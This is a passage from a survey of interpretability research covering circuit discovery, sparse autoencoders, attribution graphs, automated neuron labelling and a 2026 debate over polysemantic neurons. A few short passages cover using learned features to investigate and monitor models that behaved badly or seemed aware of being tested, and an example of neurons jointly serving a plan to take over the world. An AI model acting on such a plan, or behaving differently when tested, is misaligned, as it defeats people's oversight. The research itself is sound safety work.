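For GPT-2 small, that reduces the number of passes by a factor of almost 11,000. The reduction in computation is somewhat smaller because a backward pass takes more computation than a forward one. The published ACDC algorithm makes one test per connection, so its number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, although Syed and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. Even quadratic growth requires a lot of computation in a large model.

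The estimate is less accurate because it extrapolates the effect in a straight line. If an activation goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient at 2 is 0.4, the estimated effect is 1.2. But if the effect levels off along the way, the true effect might be 0.6.

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching in a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The match was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as they should have been. The outliers they examined all came from connections that start at the model's input embeddings. The method also fails completely with the KL divergence as its measure, because the gradient is zero before anything is patched.

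Even so, the fast method recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, which the paper calls surprising. One reason may be that a method can score well on the benchmark by ranking connections correctly, even if it estimates the size of their effects poorly. The paper recommends running the fast method first and then ACDC on the connections that remain, which improved the results on the Python task. If the fast method keeps 1,000 connections, ACDC needs 1,000 runs per pair of prompts instead of 32,923.

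Later work tries to reduce the error. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes a version of the method that integrates the gradient over several points between the two activations to make the resulting circuits more faithful. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction for the curve in the effect.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

All of these circuits come from small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same tools on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice, exam-style questions, and kept to six topics on which Chinchilla did well.

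The study covered only the last part of the task, in which the model has identified the right answer and must output the matching letter. Smaller models cannot do this. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion weights was right 26% of the time when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The full model was right 68% of the time with letters and 65% with text.

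Lieberum and colleagues avoided patching every part of the model by first calculating each part's direct contribution to the letter scores. This took only one run per prompt, because each head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream. Of 5,200 heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The researchers then patched these 45, first individually and then together, and the full set recovered most of the model's performance on the chosen questions.

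The most informative group was the *correct-letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. They depend on earlier heads that bring information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Other heads in the set attend to all four letters about equally, or always to the same letter.

So far the tools had worked at the larger scale. The difficulties began when the researchers asked what information the correct-letter heads use. They found that they could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions stood for "Nth item in a list". To test this, they changed the prompts:

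| Change | Result with the three-dimensional version |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random letters such as O, E, B, P instead of A, B, C, D | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 instead of letters | Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads did not seem to contribute |

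A true "Nth item" feature would not depend on which letters label the items. The explanation therefore worked well for A to D, partly for other letters, and not at all for numbers. Lieberum and colleagues also described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its labels were only approximately correct and might mislead readers about an unusual list such as 1, 2, C, D.

The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They also had not found most of the circuit before the final stage. They described identifying and classifying parts by hand as very labour-intensive, and one team member had to redesign the code extensively before it could handle large models.

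### Larger models since 2023

Since then, work on the largest models has mostly moved from studying attention heads to studying learned features. Each attribution graph built from these features covers one prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues explained a family of sentences.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) still describe larger networks, more natural data and more complex tasks as a challenge. They also say that current methods often give inconsistent results and often find circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour. GPT-2 small is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* returned to it in 2026, partly because the new findings could be compared with the earlier circuit.

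A circuit does not necessarily carry over to the next larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the scores, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### How hard the search is in theory

Adolfi and colleagues asked whether better algorithms could remove the difficulty. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made only of layers of neurons, and defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons. One of their problems was to find a circuit in a given network that is no larger than a set size and gives the same output as the whole network on one given input.

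Finding a circuit is harder than checking a proposed one, which only requires running it. A network with 60 neurons has about 10^18 subsets of neurons, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search problem are NP-hard, and some versions are harder still. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard version in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

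The usual workarounds for such a result do not help much. Keeping the network shallow does not make the problem easy. For many of the problems, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out efficient algorithms that come close to the best answer or give the right answer with high probability.

More modest questions are tractable, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, though it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. A researcher can find one by switching off neurons one after another, in any fixed order, until the output changes. The neurons still on just before the change form the circuit, and the neuron that caused the change is the breaking point. For 60 neurons this takes at most 60 runs.

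ACDC makes a similar trade-off. It considers each connection only once, so it finishes quickly but is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. In one experiment by Conmy and colleagues, the result depended on the order in which ACDC visited the connections. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to combine automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

The hardness proofs show that some networks and inputs would defeat any efficient algorithm, but not that GPT-2 small is one of those networks. Adolfi and colleagues think this worst case is a fair guide to practice, and cite experiments in which existing methods gave unfaithful or conflicting circuits. I find this evidence weak, because a poor method would produce the same failures on an easy problem.

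One of their results rules out efficient algorithms that are wrong on only a small number of inputs, so it applies to more than isolated bad cases. But those inputs include every possible network, with any weights, and training produces only a tiny fraction of these. An algorithm could work on every network that people actually train and still fail on many of the others.

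## Replacing neurons with learned features

Wang and colleagues explained how attention heads in GPT-2 small choose between two names, but they left the neurons in the MLPs unexplained. Polysemantic neurons are hard to explain one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many researchers now train a second network to rewrite activations as a list of learned features, and study those features instead of the neurons.

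### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which features share neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. It has to record whether a text is in French, whether it contains computer code and whether it mentions a city. Each feature gets its own direction:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
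| French | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Code | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| City | −0.50 | −0.87 |

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. A French text with no code or city produces the activations (1, 0). The reading for French is 1 and the other two are zero, so the layer has recorded all three features correctly.

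A French text that contains code produces the sum of two rows, (0.5, 0.87). The readings for French and code are then 0.5 each, so they identify the right features but understate their strengths. If all three features are present, the three rows sum to zero and the layer records nothing.

Superposition therefore works only when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. Sparsity is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most texts. A layer with thousands of neurons also has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less than the three above.

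Neurons can have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models that could activate only one neuron at a time, which rules out superposition, and some neurons still had several meanings. They give the example of a single neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesised cause of such neurons.

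### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model's activations are sums of a few directions, researchers can try to recover those directions. A *sparse autoencoder* does this in two steps:

feature strengths: fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The directions dᵢ form the *dictionary*, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts the weights and the dictionary to minimise this loss, averaged over billions of tokens:

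loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, assuming every direction has length 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Nobody specifies in advance what the features should mean.

The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the autoencoder gives it strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) believed this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harmed their results. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) penalised the number of active features instead of their strength. Their autoencoders set any value below a learned threshold to zero and leave larger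 values unchanged.

Either penalty can also favour the wrong features. To reconstruct the French text with code exactly, an autoencoder with separate entries for French and code needs both at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "French text with code" gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of λ. If the dictionary has room and the combination is common, training may produce the combined entry even though the model treats the two properties separately. Researchers have seen this in toy models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists whether it happens in real dictionaries as an open question.

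Anyone training a dictionary has to choose its size and how many features may be active at once. A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better at the same sparsity but takes more compute. Allowing fewer active features makes each token easier to interpret but increases the reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues write that the field has no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, so they released several versions at different levels of sparsity.

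### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, and concentrated on one with 4,096 entries. They chose sparse autoencoders over more powerful methods partly because those methods might find features that the model cannot access.

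By May 2024, Templeton and colleagues had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They studied only the residual stream halfway through the network, where training was cheaper than on an MLP layer and they expected to find abstract features. They trained three dictionaries:

| Entries | Share that never activated on 10 million tokens | Entries still in use | Features for San Francisco |
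|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | About 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | About 12 million | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features in each dictionary were active on an average token. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many in use.

The strongest activations of one well-known feature in the largest dictionary are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. These include references in other languages and in pictures, although Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionary only on text. Some weaker activations are on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. To test the label "Golden Gate Bridge", the researchers had another AI model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations, and it judged the strong ones highly consistent with the label. When they set the feature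 to ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

These tests show that the concept is usually present when the feature is strongly active, and that the feature affects the output. It is harder to show that the feature activates whenever the concept appears, and Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure this at scale.

They also found evidence that many features were missing. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion entries in use.

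The computing needed to train a dictionary of features grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. If the amount of data must also grow in proportion to the number of features, ten times as many features would need about a hundred times the computing. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude contains. They wrote that finding all of them in every layer would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and said the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

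### What a public set of dictionaries costs

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. The company's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger collection for Gemma 3.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion weights, selected layers of the 27-billion version | All five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights |
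| Entries per dictionary | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
| Reported scale | Over 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3 | Over 1 trillion weights trained |

Much of the work comes from covering every layer. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The two smaller Gemma 2 models have 26 and 42 layers, or 204 sites in total. With two dictionary sizes at every site, that makes 408 dictionaries, not counting extra ones for selected layers. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, the release contains more than 2,000.

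One site in the 9-billion-weight model produces roughly 3,500 four-byte numbers per token, so storing its activations for 8 billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues could have rerun Gemma for each dictionary instead, but they calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

The number of entries, or *width*, determines the size of the autoencoder. For each entry, the autoencoder needs about 3,500 weights to read the activations and another 3,500 to reconstruct them. A dictionary with 131,000 entries therefore has about 0.9 billion weights. One with a million entries has over 7 billion, nearly as many as the model it describes.

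Someone who already knows which layer to study can train a single dictionary, which takes much less compute than a full collection. Training a dictionary with 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight TPUv3 chips, Google's AI processors. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, not counting the time needed to run Gemma to produce the activations.

### From features to attribution graphs

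A dictionary lists the features that are active at one point in a model, but does not show how the model computed them. Researchers use *transcoders* to study that computation. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it approximates a step of the computation using features that people can try to label.

A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a feature in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. This helps when a model spreads one feature over several layers, but it requires many more weights and much more computation. The number of sets of output weights grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, so a 20-layer model needs 210 sets instead of 20. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to make the computation grow roughly linearly, but they still trained cross-layer transcoders only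 for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, introduced attribution graphs and used them on an 18-layer language model. Building a graph for one prompt involves these steps:

1. Run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token.
2. Add an *error node* for each difference between a real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation. With these nodes included, the imitation gives the same output as the model on this prompt.
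3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the model's scaling factors. The direct effects between features then become simple products and sums.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on every later feature and on the scores for the next token.
5. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, group similar ones, and change some of them in the real model to see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

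Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 0.3. Its direct effect on the later feature is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If an input token adds 0.1 and error nodes add 0.3, the later feature's total input is 1.0, and the graph cannot explain the 30% that comes from error nodes.

McDougall and colleagues compared graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where a model has to complete the abbreviation. A graph from a cross-layer transcoder accounted for more of the influence on the output than a graph with the same number of features from separate transcoders. Wider transcoders allow more detailed graphs but can require a very large amount of computation on large models, so narrow ones are often more practical.

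A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, which Willison summarises in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the model used similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages.

Reading a graph takes far longer than generating the model's answer. When Anthropic announced the two papers, it said that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of tens of words. According to Knowledge Atlas, an unofficial collection of research notes, about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. If each attempt took three hours, one useful graph would take about twelve hours of work, though researchers may abandon unpromising graphs sooner.

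The fixed attention patterns are a serious limitation, because a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended to a particular token. In the sentence about Mary and John, the main question was why the name-mover heads attended to Mary, and an attribution graph would not explain that. Knowledge Atlas also notes that graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output.

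In May 2025, Anthropic made the method available for popular open models. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

### Missing features and unexplained error

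The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. How much the remaining error affects the output depends on where it occurs. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 with their reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Errors in the residual stream worsened predictions more than errors in the output of one MLP or attention layer, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

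Enlarging the dictionary can split existing features into more specific ones and add features for new concepts. The single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest, so a researcher's list of features depends partly on the chosen dictionary size. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near the San Francisco feature in the smallest.

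For a narrow domain, the missing features may matter more than the total number found. Chemical elements that were common in the training text almost always had their own features, while rare ones did not. A general-purpose dictionary could therefore lack features for the specialist terms that a medical or legal study depends on. But several features can together represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

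A readable label is also weak evidence by itself, because automated interpretability scores may not distinguish trained networks from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

### Comparisons with simple probes

Researchers can also find a property in a model's activations with a *linear probe*, which needs no dictionary and very little computing. They collect examples with and without the property, then find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. But they have to choose the property and label the examples first.

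Templeton and colleagues compared a few dictionary features with probes, and the features did better. They built each probe from the same handful of examples they had used to find the feature, by subtracting the activations on examples without the relevant property from those on examples with it. They could not interpret any of the probes from the texts that activated them most. In most cases, adding the probe's direction to the activations also failed to change Claude's behaviour as expected, even where changing the feature had worked. They limited their conclusion to cases with very few examples.

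Larger studies have been less favourable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets to test dictionary features in conditions where they might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the best choice from the ordinary methods alone.

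Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds absent from the training data. Linear probes did better than classifiers built on dictionary features. The team then deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

*AxBench* (2025) tested methods for finding concepts in a model and for steering its output towards them. Simple methods based on differences in average activations were best at finding concepts, and ordinary prompting was best at steering. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

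Defenders of dictionaries reply that probes can find only what someone thought to look for. A dictionary can suggest properties that nobody had listed, and the comparisons above mostly measure detection of properties that researchers had already named. This defence is reasonable, but it supports a narrower use than many researchers first hoped for. A probe is the sensible place to start when the question is whether the model represents a particular property. The evidence that dictionaries help with discovery is also mainly individual examples, because nobody has a complete list of a large model's features to score a dictionary against.

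Google DeepMind says a newer training technique in Gemma Scope 2 finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws in the earlier collection. But McDougall and colleagues still list comparisons with simple methods on practical tasks among the open problems. They also say they are less interested in new autoencoder designs than in using existing tools to investigate strange behaviour.

### How researchers use the tools in 2026

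Anthropic uses sparse autoencoders mainly to investigate behaviour that has already caused concern. According to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start with a conversation in which a model behaved badly and look for important features that were active in it, such as those related to distress or to the model's awareness of being tested. They can then use these features to monitor other conversations, or build attribution graphs to examine the behaviour more closely.

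The number of feature activations to examine is still a problem. If 100 features are active at each token, a 1,000-token conversation has 100,000 feature activations. Many of them concern grammar or particular words rather than the behaviour being studied. Comparing carefully matched prompts can narrow the list, but Anthropic still describes the work as unwieldy.

In one experiment, researchers averaged the residual stream over each user or assistant turn, then trained a dictionary on the averages. If 100 features are active, a researcher has 100 items to examine for the whole turn. They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights. In one conversation, the assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature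 in the dictionary trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Averaging also loses detail. The team asked another AI model to pick out a turn from a random set of ten, using only that turn's features. The model succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often capture exact words. But when it judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the averaged ones 77% of the time. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results as preliminary.

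Researchers outside the large companies can use public collections of learned features without paying to train their own. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets visitors explore safety-related features in the 27-billion-weight chat version of Gemma 3.

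## Using AI systems to read neurons and activations

A dictionary with millions of features needs labels before anyone can use it, and nobody can read example texts for that many features, so researchers have language models write the labels. The same approach works on a model's own neurons, and in late 2026 this reopened the question of whether researchers had needed dictionaries at all.

### How OpenAI labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL

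Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model of the GPT-2 family. For each neuron, the procedure had three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that showed how strongly the neuron had activated at each token, and wrote a short description. InfoQ (2023) gives the example "phrases related to community".
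2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations and gave the description a score.

The main score was the correlation between the two sets of numbers, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. Here is an invented example for the description above:

| | The | local | community | hall | reopened |
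|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.75, so the predictions can account for 56% of the variance in the real activations (0.75 squared). The description is right about "community" but omits the neuron's response to the word after it.

Most of the descriptions were poor. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses a lower standard and counts 5,203 neurons whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance, or 1.7%. That percentage became the usual measure of how little anyone understood about neurons in language models. Bricken and colleagues' results from the same year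 were similarly poor. The median neuron in their one-layer model scored 0 on their 14-point rubric because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

A neuron with a low score may still be understandable. The model that writes the description may have missed the pattern, or the model that predicts activations from it may have predicted badly from a good description. A single description also suits some neurons badly. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, a one-sentence description has to be vague or leave something out. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to sort the texts that strongly activate a neuron into groups and describe each group separately. Researchers who use such a method should report the number of groups along with the score, since they could "explain" any neuron by giving every text its own group.

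Labels have become cheap. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in 2024 that its open pipeline could label 1.5 million dictionary features of GPT-2 for about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 (roughly 0.1 cents per label), or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (roughly 0.6 cents). At the lower price, labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost less than $300. Later systems used models trained specifically to write descriptions, generated several candidates per neuron and kept the best one.

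### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

Nick Cammarata co-wrote "Zoom In", the essay that introduced the cat-and-car neuron, and later had the original idea for the OpenAI project. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, disputes much of what the field had concluded from both. He argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that they can study most neurons directly without first training a dictionary. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

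Cammarata starts with the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that round shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds pool tables, and says that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because only the "V shapes" description predicts a response to a pool table.

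According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. So the two descriptions are consistent about the original images but differ on whether the network combined two things at random.

Cammarata's second example is the car feature that InceptionV1 appeared to spread across several dog neurons. He and Chris Olah found that circuit in 2019 and took it as a sign that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

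Cammarata then looks at the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks represent coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network has one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. Under the superposition account, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

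### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks that during training, a neuron instead extends its role to something related, then to something related to that. He calls this *recursive generalization*. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

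In another case, a neuron in a large language model responded to "pr", to web addresses written in Base64 (a code that turns data into letters and digits), and to some Bengali. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that this mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them, then translated the Bengali and found "pr" again.

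If superposition is the explanation, and a network packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, then the features that share a neuron should have nothing else in common. Recursive generalization instead predicts that neurons branch, so each addition should be close to something the neuron already detected, and saved copies of the network from different points in training should show the additions arriving in order. Cammarata says he tracked the least legible neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1 and saw them begin to detect things close to what they already detected.

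Copies of a network saved during training are much better evidence than a plausible story about a neuron in the trained network, because a person or a language model can connect almost any two concepts in three or four steps. For example, "cat" leads to "leopard", then to "Jaguar", then to "car". Such a story would need support from training or from correct predictions about new inputs.

### What the 70% and 90% figures count

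From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%.

A pole is one of the two directions in which a neuron can be strongly active, positive or negative. Many recent language models use neurons that multiply two quantities:

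activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of activations entering the MLP, and g and u are two sets of weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so SiLU(g · x) works as a gate on u · x. If g · x is 2, SiLU turns it into 1.76, and the neuron's activation is about 5.3 when u · x is 3 and about −5.3 when u · x is −3. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is only about −0.2 even when u · x is 3.

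The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream. Strong negative activations therefore push the residual stream in the opposite direction from strong positive ones, and the two can occur on very different texts. Describing the two poles separately makes sense, but it changes the count. A neuron with unrelated roles at its positive and negative poles counts as two poles with one role each, though it could also be counted as one polysemantic neuron.

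Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. Hindustan Times reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

| Model and year | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose GPT-4 description captured over half the variance | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons judged to have one main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
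| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles judged to have one main job | About 90% |

A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain much of the difference between 1.7% and 70%. The change in criterion can explain much more of it. In 2023, a neuron counted only if one model could predict its activations fairly well from another model's description. In the newer audits, a neuron counts if its strong activations appear to have one main subject, even if its exact activations are hard to predict.

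The result also depends on the cutoff below which researchers ignore weak activations. Cammarata writes that including weak activations tends to add related subjects rather than make a neuron illegible. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. When Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in a few small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3.

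### The objections, and Cammarata's answers

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and was lead author of the 2023 work on modular addition, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and several of its examples still look polysemantic.

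Cammarata concedes part of this in his essay. He writes that the exact percentage depends on what someone accepts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. He did not think a single score was important, but included one because early readers felt lost without it. He thinks it matters more why things share a neuron. He also suggests that "polysemantic" often describes an observer who has not yet found a good explanation more than it describes the neuron.

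This is a fair answer if the dispute is about superposition. It helps less in a narrow domain, where whether a meaning is too broad depends on the distinctions the job requires. Suppose a neuron in a medical model responds to both harmless and dangerous moles. "Moles" is one concept on any reasonable definition, but a doctor needs to know how the model tells the two kinds apart, and the label doesn't explain that.

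Mowshowitz considers the work solid and important but objects to the comparison with 2023. He says that interpretability did not make a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%. The figures come from different models and count different units. The audit of GPT-2 XL fixes that problem by using the original model, but it applies a different criterion. A direct comparison would require scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons with the 2023 procedure.

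Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were correct. He argues that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. In his example, as Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of labels for individual neurons does not cover such combinations. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and behaviour can depend on many more than two neurons at once.

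Cammarata expects the combinations to get easier as the work proceeds. He compares the network to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it, and thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part someone cares about. He describes the last step of his argument, that this might be most of what the field needs, as highly speculative. Nobody has yet explained enough of a large language model to see whether this effect is strong. If he is right, even someone with a limited budget would have to explain the whole network in order to explain one domain.

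The public reaction split roughly by profession. Some OpenAI employees called the essay historic, while Mowshowitz quotes an observer who found interpretability researchers much calmer. OpenAI was not neutral, as it had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Dean Ball, one of the enthusiasts at OpenAI, was more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from that.

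### The technical companion

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper replaces judgements about meaning with tests that a description can fail. Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check, and it does not directly confirm the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B because it studies a different model.

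To test whether weak activations matter, the team first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest positive activations, above the 97th percentile, and its strongest negative ones, below the 3rd. This supports Cammarata's choice to concentrate on strong activations. The average loss on ordinary text could still hide a larger increase on a rare kind of input, so someone working on a narrow domain should repeat the test on text from that domain.

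The researchers then studied each neuron's role in its circuits by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into *modes*, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, though these have only a few modes.

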